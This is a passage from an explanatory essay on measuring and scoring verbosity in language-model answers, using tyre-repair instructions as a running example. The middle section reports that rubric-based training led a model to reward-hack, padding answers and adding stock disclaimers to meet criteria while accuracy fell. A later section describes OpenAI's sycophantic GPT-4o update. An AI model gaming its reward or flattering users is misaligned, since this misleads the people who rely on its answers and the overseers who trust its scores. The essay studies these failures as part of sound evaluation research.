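| D | Practised | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The table has no column for explanations that guide a choice because none of the versions contains one.

D's four additional sentences are checkpoints for a novice but padding for an experienced cyclist, who makes both checks out of habit. The sentences on valves and weekly pressure checks are optional extras for a novice and padding for anyone who already knows this material. The comparison of tools is an optional extra for both readers, since even an experienced cyclist may not know the latest multi-tools.

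The closing sentence, that the tyre is ready to ride, is padding in B. In C it is wrong for a novice, because the thorn may still be in the tyre and the sentence gives the reader a reason to stop looking. A practised cyclist has probably already checked for the thorn, but C's missing step stays in the last column for both readers because the instructions are still incomplete.

C's one missing step matters more than its 19 extras, so the evaluator should look at the last two columns first. Turning these counts into a score requires a rubric that gives the labels different weights.

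### YapBench and the shortest sufficient answer

YapBench, the test that Borisov and colleagues published in January 2026, measures surplus text without labelling any sentences. Each of its 304 requests has a minimal sufficient answer as its baseline. If a response to request $i$ has $L_i$ characters and the baseline has $B_i$, then

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max\{0,\; L_i - B_i\} .$$

The baseline for a request to count the lines in a file is a 14-character command. A response that also explained the command had 173 characters, so its score was 159, the difference between the two lengths.

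The test includes 60 unclear inputs, such as "42" or "help", 126 requests for a simple fact and 118 requests for one line of code. For the unclear inputs, the baseline is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. A model's overall score, the YapIndex, is the average of its median scores in these three categories. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had the lowest index of the 76 models, 22.7, based on medians of 18, 36 and 14 characters. GLM-4.5 had the highest, 1,427.

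Later models tended to be slightly wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21. The overall score can also hide large differences between categories. For example, GPT-5 added a median of 8.5 characters to its answers on simple facts and 272.5 to its answers to unclear inputs.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that almost any model can handle its easy requests. But the extra text can still contain mistakes. When asked for the smallest planet, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km, then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km, was larger. YapBench counts that claim as surplus, just like the true facts around it, while the deletion test would label it wrong.

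This method has worse problems with instructions. If A is the baseline, D's checkpoints would count as surplus, while a copy of A without the tyre check would be shorter than the baseline and get a perfect score of zero. Using D as the baseline for novices would remove the penalty for checkpoints, but A and the copy without the tyre check would both score zero.

Borisov and colleagues revised or removed requests when people disagreed about the minimal answer. That rule would probably exclude most instructions for physical tasks. They plan to add step-by-step instructions as a separate control, so that answers don't score better for being too short.

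A short answer also doesn't necessarily contain fewer extras. In *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, Kim and Kim (2026) asked models for explanations from only one perspective, such as the economic causes of Rome's fall. On the simplest questions, GPT-5's answers averaged 465 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 44% of their explanations fitted the requested perspective. When the researchers supplied the relevant facts, the answers shrank to 206 tokens, but the share that fitted rose only to about 49%. The model had mostly compressed the unwanted material instead of leaving it out.

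### How consistently people and models rate verbosity

Rating a response's verbosity is quicker than labelling each of its sentences. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had about 1,000 annotators rate responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness and verbosity. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

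| | Helpfulness | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| First annotations | 0.465 | 0.342 |
| After clearer guidelines and quality checks | 0.706 | 0.536 |
| After final filtering | 0.791 | 0.548 |

Agreement on verbosity improved but stayed well below agreement on helpfulness. Even the improved figures overstate agreement, because the researchers kept only the three ratings of each response that agreed most closely and excluded about half of all annotations.

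The scale may be part of the problem. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a response counts as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or rich detail. On such a scale, D would get the same rating as a copy of A padded to the same length.

HelpSteer2 reports a correlation of just 0.06 between verbosity and helpfulness, and takes this as a good sign that wordiness had little influence on the annotators. But a verbosity scale that mixes useful detail with padding could produce the same result if detail raised helpfulness ratings and padding lowered them.

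Model judges need to know that a high verbosity rating doesn't mean higher quality. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) uses a prompt that presents verbosity as a description, "not a target to maximize", and has the model rate the amount of detail relative to the request. This is sensible, but a rating of 7 out of 9 still doesn't show which sentences to cut.

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of sorting the text itself. Two of the researchers marked passages in 500 model responses, mostly to factual questions, as the minimal answer, additional information, explanation, conversational text, redundancy or irrelevance. The minimal answer made up about 42% of the text. That share wouldn't carry over to instructions from current models, because the models studied were old and some rambled.

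Both researchers marked the same 50 responses to test their agreement, which was 0.764 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They disagreed most about redundancy, especially where it was mixed in with other information. GPT-4o, given a detailed description of the categories, scored only 0.391. A newer model might do better, but an evaluator should compare its labels with human labels before relying on it.

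Training helps to some extent. In early pilots by Chang and colleagues, many annotators either treated every departure from the reference procedure as a critical failure or overlooked obvious failures in fluent text. Agreement was 0.273 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.593 after the researchers improved the training, added examples of borderline cases and selected the three people who did best on a qualification test, so some of the gain may come from selection. When those three had to agree on where the first failure occurred, agreement was only 0.307. People seem to agree more readily that instructions are faulty than on which sentence is at fault. Two evaluators should therefore label a sample independently and discuss their differences before dividing up the rest.

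### When the evaluator knows the task too well

Applying the deletion test means imagining not knowing something, which is hardest for people who know the task well. A's second step begins "Push both edges of the tyre (the beads) in towards the middle of the rim." A bicycle mechanic might label "the beads" as padding because mechanics already know the term. But in the next sentence the reader has to lift one bead over the rim, and two later steps use the word again, so a novice who never saw the definition might be lost for the rest of the job.

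None of these studies measured how often experts misjudge what novices need, so it isn't clear how many labels this would change. Two mechanics could agree on every label and still both be wrong about what a novice needs.

The mechanic should write the list of steps and check the answers for truth, order and completeness, because a novice can't tell when a step is missing. Novices should help with the other labels. After each sentence, the evaluator can ask them to point to the part it mentions and say what they would do next. Asking "Is this clear?" is less useful, because people often think they have understood when they haven't.

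It is better to ask several novices than one. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes a way of evaluating factual answers in which assessors label each piece of information as vital or merely good to have, and its importance depends on how many call it vital. Similarly, a checkpoint that four out of five novices would miss if it were cut is more worth keeping than one that only one novice would miss. If the mechanic and the novices keep disagreeing about the same kind of sentence, the evaluator can delete those sentences from half the copies and watch other novices try to do the job.

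## Scoring with a checklist without rewarding length

Labelling each sentence describes an answer but doesn't score it. A rubric produces a score by attaching points to its criteria.

Presence criteria ask whether the answer contains something useful, such as an instruction to look for a thorn. Absence criteria ask whether it avoids something unwanted, such as a false statement. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two in one formula:

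$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|} .$$

The weight $w_k$ of criterion $k$ is positive for desirable content and negative for undesirable content. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the answer has that content and to 0 if it doesn't. The score $R$ runs from 0 to 1.

If a rubric has only presence criteria, adding a paragraph to an answer can raise its score and will almost never lower it. The new paragraph may meet a criterion that the answer had missed, but it can't undo one already met unless it contradicts the earlier text. A rubric needs absence criteria too, but not on their own, because new text could then only lose points and a blank page would get full marks.

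*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) gives another common formula, which subtracts points for undesirable content and divides the result by the total of the positive points. Both formulas rank answers to the same request in the same order, but this one gives a blank page a score of zero.

### A ten-item rubric for the inner tube

Suppose an evaluator writes ten presence criteria for a novice, worth one point each. The first six check for the necessary steps already listed, and the other four check for things a thorough answer might mention.

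| The answer tells the reader | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| to take the wheel off and let the air out | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| how to remove the old tube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| to find and remove whatever made the hole | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| how to fit the new tube and its valve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| how to get the tyre back on | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| to inflate the tyre and refit the wheel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
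| how to check for a trapped tube | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| about the types of valve | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| which tools to buy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| to check the pressure every week | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **8** | **7** |

B and C should come last for a novice, but they take the first two places. C beats D even though C's readers may leave the thorn in the tyre. Each of the last three criteria looks reasonable on its own, because real cycling guides cover all three subjects.

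Deleting those three criteria helps, but not enough. D then scores 7 points and C scores 5, while A and B tie on 6 because no remaining criterion accounts for B's 18 additional sentences. The evaluator therefore replaces the deleted criteria with three absence criteria, which give one point each for no optional extras, no padding and no false statements. The table also includes a copy of A without the tyre check.

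| | A | B | C | D | A without the tyre check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven presence criteria | 6 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| No optional extras | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No padding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No false statements | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **7** | **5** | **10** | **8** |
| **Total with a gate** | **9** | **7** | **0** | **10** | **0** |

C loses the point for false statements because it ends by telling the novice that the tyre is ready to ride. The four original versions are now in the right order even without the gate. But the copy of A scores 8 and beats B because its brevity makes up for a missing step. B's instructions are long-winded but they work, while the copy's may not.

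A gate prevents this by setting the score to zero if the answer contains a critical error, which here is leaving out the search for the thorn. The evaluator could instead make the search worth three points, which would put the copy of A below B. But adding a few more absence criteria could put the copy ahead again, whereas a gate would keep its score at zero.

Dhole and colleagues criticise ordinary weighted checklists because adding up points treats every criterion as independent, when some are prerequisites and others should override the rest. For example, if a patient is allergic to penicillin, recommending amoxicillin without a warning should outweigh whatever the answer gets right. Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese medical test described by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, applies this kind of override.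 Any safety-critical error, including leaving out a required calculation, sets the score for that question to zero.

However, one mistaken mark can now give a good answer a score of zero. The errors that trigger a zero should therefore be few and chosen before anyone reads the answers, and a person should confirm each zero.

### Training on presence criteria

A rubric that slightly favours length does limited harm if an evaluator uses it once, but it can do much more when developers use its scores to train a model. The model may then learn to raise its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure, which is called reward hacking.

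Mahmoud and colleagues looked for it by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on about 12,500 medical questions. Each question had its own rubric, and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked the answers. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics and absence criteria only 8.6%. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that this imbalance arises because it is easy to list facts an answer should include but impossible to list every way it might mislead.

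Three stronger models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 2,086 | 5,778 |
| Presence criteria met | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence criteria met | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| Rating for completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Rating for factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Rating for conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
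| Overall rating | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The three judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of the questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. The biggest gain was on criteria that required safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor. Answers met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%, perhaps because a stock sentence can satisfy them.

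Across successive stages of training, the correlation between length and the share of criteria met was 0.525 for presence criteria and −0.005 for absence criteria.

The fall in factual correctness may reflect a larger number of claims rather than a higher error rate. Answers that met more presence criteria made more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of incorrect claims was almost unrelated to the presence score (a correlation of −0.008). The judges' instructions set a rating of 5 for one or two errors and 3 for three or four. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims has one error on average and an answer with 60 has three, so the longer answer would typically get a lower rating. For a reader who acts on every claim, the number of errors matters more than the rate.

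The link between presence criteria and length is correlational. Comparing answers to the same question at different stages of training controls for question difficulty, but length and presence scores both rose during training, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each kind of training only once. To show that the rubrics caused the growth, someone would have to repeat the training with more weight on absence criteria and see whether the answers stayed shorter, which they suggest as a next step.

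The judges without rubrics weren't neutral about length either, because they were told to rate conciseness and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Those instructions may explain some of the fall in the overall rating. Also, no people rated the answers.

The pattern also appeared on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, and the correctness rating fell from 4.78 to 4.36. The greater weight of absence criteria in HealthBench (22.5%) can't explain the smaller growth, because the model never trained on HealthBench's criteria.

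### Judges who give credit too easily

The judge's strictness also matters. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the weaker GPT-4o mini to mark the medical answers during training, length grew 4.1 times instead of 2.8 times, and the overall rating fell further. They examined about 53,000 cases in which the training judge gave credit and all three stronger models did not, and found three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers.

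Sometimes a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted only some of them. Several criteria in the bicycle rubric could have this problem. For example, "inflate the tyre and refit the wheel" is two requirements. A working rubric should split such criteria, even if that makes more than ten items.

In other cases the judge credited something that the answer only implied. A judge could read C, assume that anyone replacing a tube would look for the thorn, and award the point. The remedy is to require the judge to quote the sentence that meets the criterion, and to give no credit if it can't.

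The remaining mistakes came from matching the topic instead of the content. "Thorns and glass cause many punctures" is about the right subject, but it doesn't tell the reader to search the tyre. A criterion that begins with "mentions" makes this mistake more likely. "Tells the reader to feel around the inside of the tyre" is harder to satisfy by accident, but it would also penalise an answer that gives another working method. "Tells the reader how to find whatever made the hole" avoids both problems.

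### Rubric training that shortened answers

Training on a rubric doesn't always make answers longer. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) condensed the physicians' criteria for one part of HealthBench into 29 general ones. For each request, a model selected the relevant criteria, about 11 or 12 on average, and training rewarded answers that met them. Many of the 29 are presence criteria, but one is that the response should not be long, redundant or verbose, and another is that it should not invent clinical information.

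After this training, answers averaged 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model. Training on the physicians' own criteria also shortened them, to 425 tokens.

A shorter answer can be more accurate. In one example, a user wanted a few facts about a child's ear infection rearranged as a clinical note. The original model added examination findings the user hadn't reported, along with advice about pain relief and warning signs. The trained model only rearranged the facts it was given. Its note scored 0.82, and the original model's scored −0.25.

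The two training studies differ in too many other ways to credit the criterion against verbosity for the shorter answers. Yang and colleagues started from different models and trained them on tasks such as rewriting notes, where there is often little to add. They also put the criteria into the prompt during training, so the model could read that it shouldn't be verbose. Their result does show that answers can be shorter even when a rubric has many presence criteria. They warn that shorter answers don't rule out reward hacking, because a model could still learn stock phrases or neglect whatever the criteria leave out.

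### A fixed deduction for length

Another approach leaves the criteria alone and subtracts points for length afterwards. OpenAI does this in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks taken from clinicians' conversations with a chatbot. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA* that the rule subtracts 0.0000294 from a 0-to-1 score for every character beyond 2,000, on the assumption that shorter answers may be denser in information and more desirable. They mention no bonus for answers below 2,000 characters.

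An answer of 4,383 characters is 2,383 over the threshold, so it loses $2{,}383 \times 0.0000294 \approx 0.070$. An answer of 2,789 characters loses $789 \times 0.0000294 \approx 0.023$. Cutting the first to the length of the second reduces the penalty by about 0.047, or 4.7 points out of 100.

To set such a coefficient, an evaluator needs to know how much a model can raise its score just by writing more. Zhao and colleagues report that OpenAI estimated this from scores at different levels of verbosity. To adapt the method for Med Evidence Bench, they asked two models to interpret the same cases in three ways: concisely but completely, in detail, and with no instruction about length. They fitted a straight line to the average scores and lengths for each model on each of two kinds of case. The slopes averaged 0.0000575 per character, about twice OpenAI's coefficient.

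This slope reflects useful content as well as wasted words. A model asked for detail may add both a necessary warning and padding, and both affect the score, so subtracting the slope also removes points earned by the warning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the slope mixes length with content, and they use the adjusted scores only to check their rankings. The order of the ten models stayed the same on cases built from real laboratory reports and changed slightly on simpler ones.

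The adjustment also adds points to answers shorter than a reference length, which is 1,730 characters for the laboratory cases. A blank page would gain $1{,}730 \times 0.0000575 \approx 0.10$, unless the judge treated its omissions as a critical error. Without this bonus, a short answer could avoid a deduction for length but couldn't gain points for being short.

### A system tuned to the deduction

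Cruz and Rey-Blanco built a medical system, then adapted it to OpenAI's rule. They told it to keep answers within 3,000 characters by cutting filler and preambles, but never doses, time limits or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, the lengths used in the calculation above.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the score rose by only 1.06 points, from 61.66 to 62.72. If the smaller deduction added about 4.7 points, the score before the deduction must have fallen by roughly 3.6. This suggests the cuts removed some content that the criteria rewarded, despite the instruction to keep it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the final score fell by 1.86 points. Both changes in the final scores are smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about two points in each score, so neither shows clearly whether the shorter answers were better.

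The researchers argue that the important content survived, because the number of answers scoring zero fell from 83 to 80. That is weak support, since an answer can lose several useful details without dropping to zero. They also found that answers under 2,000 characters averaged 0.47, compared with 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000 and 0.71 for those between 4,000 and 5,000. Harder questions may need longer answers, so we can't infer an ideal length from these averages, but they are a reason not to assume that the shortest answers are best.

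They object more broadly that a fixed deduction can penalise content a clinician needs, such as references, caveats or the reason a drug is unsafe for a particular patient. They propose having clinicians check how quality changes with length, and exempting from the deduction references and supplementary material that make an answer easier to verify.

### Deductions, absence criteria and word limits

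A length deduction is easy to apply consistently, because a computer can count characters and nobody has to decide what is padding. But OpenAI's deduction would barely change the scores in the bicycle example. A has about 700 characters, D about 1,050 and B about 2,100, so B would lose 0.003. On the first ten-item rubric, each criterion is worth 0.1, enough to offset the deduction for about 3,400 characters beyond the threshold. A model could add a page about valves to meet one more criterion and still raise its score.

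The evaluator could start the deduction at 700 characters and make it large enough to lower B from 0.9 to A's 0.6. That would take about 0.00021 per character, seven times OpenAI's rate. D would then lose 0.075 and score 0.625, just ahead of A, but only because the rubric has a criterion for one of D's checkpoints. Without that criterion, D would fall behind A for including useful support.

Absence criteria avoid this by penalising B's shopping advice and leaving D's checkpoints alone. They take more work to apply because someone has to judge what the reader needs, and people agree less about verbosity than about helpfulness. A single criterion is also crude, because a response with one unneeded tip loses the same point as a response with 16 sentences of them. The evaluator can give partial credit or use separate criteria for the most common extras.

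A word limit in the request gives every model the same constraint before it writes. The comparison then tests what each model includes within that limit, and a judge has less reason to favor longer answers. But the limit has to leave room for what the reader needs. A has about 140 words and D about 210, so a limit of 150 would rule out D's checkpoints, while 250 would allow them and still exclude B.

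A length limit also changes what the evaluator learns. When Zhao and colleagues asked for concise answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median length was about 500 characters, compared with 1,900 when they asked for detail. Someone who only tests models under a limit won't find out which models give too much advice in response to an ordinary question. If most users will ask how to change a tube without mentioning length, the main test should use that request, with absence criteria and a gate. The version with a limit can be a second test.

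## How human judges respond to length and style

A human judge can take in an answer's length, layout and grammar within seconds, but spotting a false statement takes knowledge or the patience to look something up. Even with a rubric or a word limit, polish can easily influence a verdict more than it should.

### Answers with planted faults

Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji, in *Style Over Substance* (2025), had people compare answers whose faults the researchers already knew. GPT-4, now a very old model, wrote 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some answers were correct, and others had one minor factual error, several minor errors or several major ones. In the rest, GPT-4 imitated an advanced or an intermediate learner of English. Each kind of answer had a full-length version and one about half as long.

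Crowd workers and expert annotators compared the answers in pairs. Wu and Aji converted these judgments into Elo ratings, a scale from chess. The average rating is 1,000, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Answer | Crowd, full length | Crowd, short | Experts, full length | Experts, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,091 | 970 | 1,162 | 1,029 |
| One minor factual error | 1,074 | 1,002 | 1,137 | 964 |
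| Several minor factual errors | 1,032 | 952 | 1,024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1,025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Advanced learner's English | 1,041 | 941 | 1,138 | 986 |
| Intermediate learner's English | 1,015 | 921 | 1,108 | 855 |

These ratings imply that crowd workers choosing between two full-length answers, one correct and one with several major errors, would pick the correct one 59% of the time, and experts 83% of the time. If the correct answer were short, crowd workers would pick the long answer with the major errors 58% of the time, and experts 31% of the time.

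Wu and Aji conclude that judges treated factual errors more leniently than shortness or bad grammar. The claim about grammar is shaky. Crowd workers rated answers with major factual errors only 10 points above answers in an intermediate learner's English, which is practically a tie, and experts rated the answers with major errors more than 200 points lower. The claim about length holds up better, even for experts, who would prefer a full-length answer with one minor error to a short correct one about 65% of the time.

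Both groups also preferred the long correct answer to the short correct one by about two to one. This may not be bias, since the longer answer had room for more useful content. The crowd's preference for long answers with major errors is harder to justify. People may have seen the errors and forgiven them because the answer was thorough. More likely, many missed the errors and chose what looked like the fuller of two correct answers. If so, warning them to ignore length wouldn't help much, because they need to be told about the errors.

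### Clinicians who also rated safety

*Preferred, Not Safer* uses judgments from clinicians, who should be better than lay readers at noticing dangerous errors in medical answers. The clinicians chose between two answers and scored both on separate criteria, from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to 2. The answers they chose tended to be longer. In 19.8% of 5,168 comparisons, the chosen answer scored no higher than the rejected one on any safety criterion. These criteria were harmlessness and accuracy and, in most cases, clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty.

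It would be easy to read the 19.8% as the share of votes that clinicians got wrong. But "no higher" includes equal scores, and equal scores were common:

| The chosen answer's score was | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| equal | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When the two answers differed in harmlessness, clinicians chose the one they had scored as safer about 93% of the time. When the answers differed in accuracy, they chose the one they had scored as more accurate about 97% of the time. So the winning answers were often safer in the clinicians' own opinion, and the paper's title overstates these results. It is also reasonable for a clinician who thinks two answers are equally safe to pick the clearer one.

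These percentages may make the clinicians look better than they are, though, because someone who has decided an answer is better may then score it higher on everything. Scores from a second clinician who hadn't seen the vote would be a stronger test.

The researchers also tried to predict the votes from different features of the answers. They measured the fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. Accuracy and harmlessness gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which they call surface features, gave 0.588, and all the features together gave 0.731.

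Completeness is more than a "surface" feature, since leaving out a dangerous drug interaction makes an answer unsafe. The combined figure is also not much higher than the figure for either group of features alone, so the two groups must overlap heavily. Because the analysis doesn't separate length from clarity and completeness, we can't tell how much credit clinicians gave to length itself.

Clinicians gave a failing accuracy score (−1 or −2) to 49.6% of the longer answers and 24.1% of the shorter ones. But difficult cases probably call for longer answers and also produce more errors. Answers to long questions also failed on accuracy more often than answers to short ones (38.7% against 23.7%).

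The evidence about whole models is weaker still, because the models didn't all answer the same questions. Some had to interpret heart tracings, a task on which about 90% of answers failed. GPT-OSS 120B was the most preferred model and had a harmlessness failure rate of 18.0%, while Llama 3.3 70B came second from last in preference and had a rate of 6.8%.

The study does establish that a vote can't replace a safety check. A vote only compares answers, so if both are dangerous, one still wins, and the result doesn't show that both should have been rejected. If a panel compares version C of the tube instructions with a sloppier answer that also omits the tyre check, C will win, but a reader who follows it may still get a second puncture.

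### Votes on public comparison sites

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers people who were using a chat application for their own purposes. The application occasionally offered them a side-by-side comparison of a reply from the model they were already using and one from a rival, with both names hidden. A response won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

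That is a large gap, but 2,000 tokens is a lot of text, roughly 1,500 words. Version B of the tube instructions is only about 280 words longer than A, so we can't tell from these figures how often B would win. Some of the shorter responses may also have been poor answers to questions that needed long ones.

Users favoured richer formatting too. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, didn't consistently use the markup that the application displayed as headings and lists. When Scale AI adjusted statistically for formatting, o3 rose from ninth place to fifth. Adjusting for length instead moved Google's wordier Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth. These adjustments have problems, which also apply to the style control on Arena's leaderboard.

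Surprisingly, users tended to prefer responses that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the responses could explain the preference. The result for length is uncertain for the same reason, since a model that writes more may also be better in ways the analysis doesn't capture.

Not all readers prefer longer text. The people who chose between plans for maths and trivia questions, and then had to carry one out, preferred the shorter plans. A user of a chat application may just want something interesting to read, whereas someone changing a tyre needs instructions to follow. Many of the requests in Scale's data were open questions, small talk or writing tasks, and for those, the votes may be close to what is worth measuring.

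*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site that the French government runs for the general public. By February 2026 the site had collected more than 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its requests were in French. Visitors don't need an account. They can react to individual messages as well as vote on the whole conversation, so a researcher can sometimes see which reply a person disliked.

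The site reveals the models' names and an estimate of the energy each one used only after the visitor votes. That estimate depends partly on how much text the model wrote, so visitors learn about the energy used by a long answer too late for it to affect their choice. Termignon and colleagues call the site's ranking indicative and warn that it depends on who visits and what they ask. For example, schools and universities use the site heavily. The team publishes the votes, so other researchers can test whether French-speaking voters reward length as Scale's users did.

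Developers can also tune a model to appeal to voters. In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on Chatbot Arena, as Arena was then called, which put it in second place. But the entry was an experimental chat version, not the model Meta had released for download. People who looked at its answers noticed that they were long and contained many emoji. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference, and published more than 2,000 of its comparisons. The downloadable version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

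We don't know everything that differed between the two versions, so we can't attribute the whole drop to style, though Arena's early analysis named style and tone as important factors. The voters may also have enjoyed the chattier model. But their votes aren't evidence about the downloadable model, or about how well either version could explain a repair.

### Approval and agreement

People can approve of a flattering response whatever its length. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

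According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, results from a small group of users looked good on measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update based on the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call."

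An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both statements are a company's accounts of its own failure, written within days, and neither includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed remains uncertain. The weakness in the evaluation is clearer. If users' approval helps train a model and then also decides whether the model is good, the evaluation is poorly suited to catching faults that the training introduced.

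*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 2,405 people in total. Some participants discussed real conflicts from their own lives with a sycophantic model and came away more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people trusted and preferred the sycophantic models. Participants also rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, according to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). These results suggest why users might not notice sycophancy, and asking judges whether an answer was objective would not have revealed it.

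People who prefer responses that agree with the user aren't always making a mistake, since users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three large collections of human preferences, including votes from Chatbot Arena, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied between collections. The difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), however, cites experiments in which sycophancy from a very friendly assistant reduced trust because people found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative.

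For instructions, the risk is greatest when the judge is also the person who made the request. The cyclist who was sure the tyre was fine may well prefer the answer that skips the tyre check. The evaluator can show the same two answers to another judge, who has no such belief to defend, and can also give the model the request without the cyclist's belief about the tyre. If the model then includes the tyre check, it was probably deferring to the user.

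### Running a panel

If an evaluator recruits a panel to compare the four versions of the tube instructions on a novice's behalf, the judges shouldn't know who or what wrote each one, or which is meant to be the improvement, just as in a trial. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, everyone talked to the same chatbot, but some people were told it was human. They rated the quality of its support at 7.12 on average, compared with 6.34 for people who knew it was an AI, and lowered their ratings after learning the truth.

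A label may have less effect on instructions than on counselling, because counselling depends more on a personal relationship than a tyre repair does. Hiding the source still takes very little effort, so the evaluator should remove model names and any sentence in which a model identifies itself. The evaluator should also vary which version appears on the left. Judges can still see length and headings after blinding.

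Next, someone who knows the job should check correctness before anyone gives an overall verdict. A bicycle mechanic can compare each answer with the list of necessary steps and reject C before its tidy layout can influence the panel. If the evaluator still wants the panel to see C, they should point out the missing step first. None of these studies tested whether this order improves verdicts. The reason for suggesting it is that crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment gave too little weight to errors they had to find themselves.

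*Preferred, Not Safer* instead corrected votes after they were cast, reversing any choice in which the clinician had given the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. Judging by the table above, this would affect at most about 6% of votes, but it changed the order of the models considerably. Unlike a check before the vote, reversing votes does nothing about pairs in which both answers are dangerous.

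Clinicians in that study agreed less about accuracy than about harmlessness, so one expert isn't enough to judge accuracy. Two mechanics should check the answers independently and consult a repair manual where they disagree.

Asking separate questions about correctness, helpfulness and language also seems sensible, so that good prose can't make up for a false statement. Wu and Aji collected separate ratings for each quality. This significantly improved the judgments made by language models, especially about factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve those made by crowd workers. One likely reason is that asking people about accuracy doesn't help them notice errors they can't otherwise see.

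Separate questions still help show why an answer won. Raters might choose B for "Which looks more thorough?" but A for "Which would you rather have beside you during the repair?", a difference that a single vote would hide. As with the labelling of sentences, mechanics should answer questions about truth, and novices should answer questions about ease of use.

This is why the panel needs both experts and non-experts. Wu and Aji's experts were much better than the crowd at rejecting major errors, and OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that users' approval had hidden. But experts are still drawn to longer answers, and a mechanic may see no point in D's checkpoints. The evaluator should therefore report the two groups' verdicts separately.

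Judges should also be able to declare a tie. If they have to choose between two equally useful answers, they may well choose by length. Suppose 100 judges compare answer A with a longer answer, B. Twenty-five find A more helpful, 15 find B more helpful and 60 see no difference. Counting each tie as half a win, A gets 55 and B gets 45. Without a tie option, if 45 of the 60 undecided judges pick B and 15 pick A, B wins by 60 to 40.

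Scale AI gives its users two kinds of tie, "both good" and "both bad." The ranking formula treats all ties alike, so the distinction is worth keeping in the results for instructions. Otherwise, two answers that both omit the tyre check would look the same as two excellent ones. Too many ties can leave the evaluator with little basis for choosing between versions, but that may be the correct result if the versions hardly differ.

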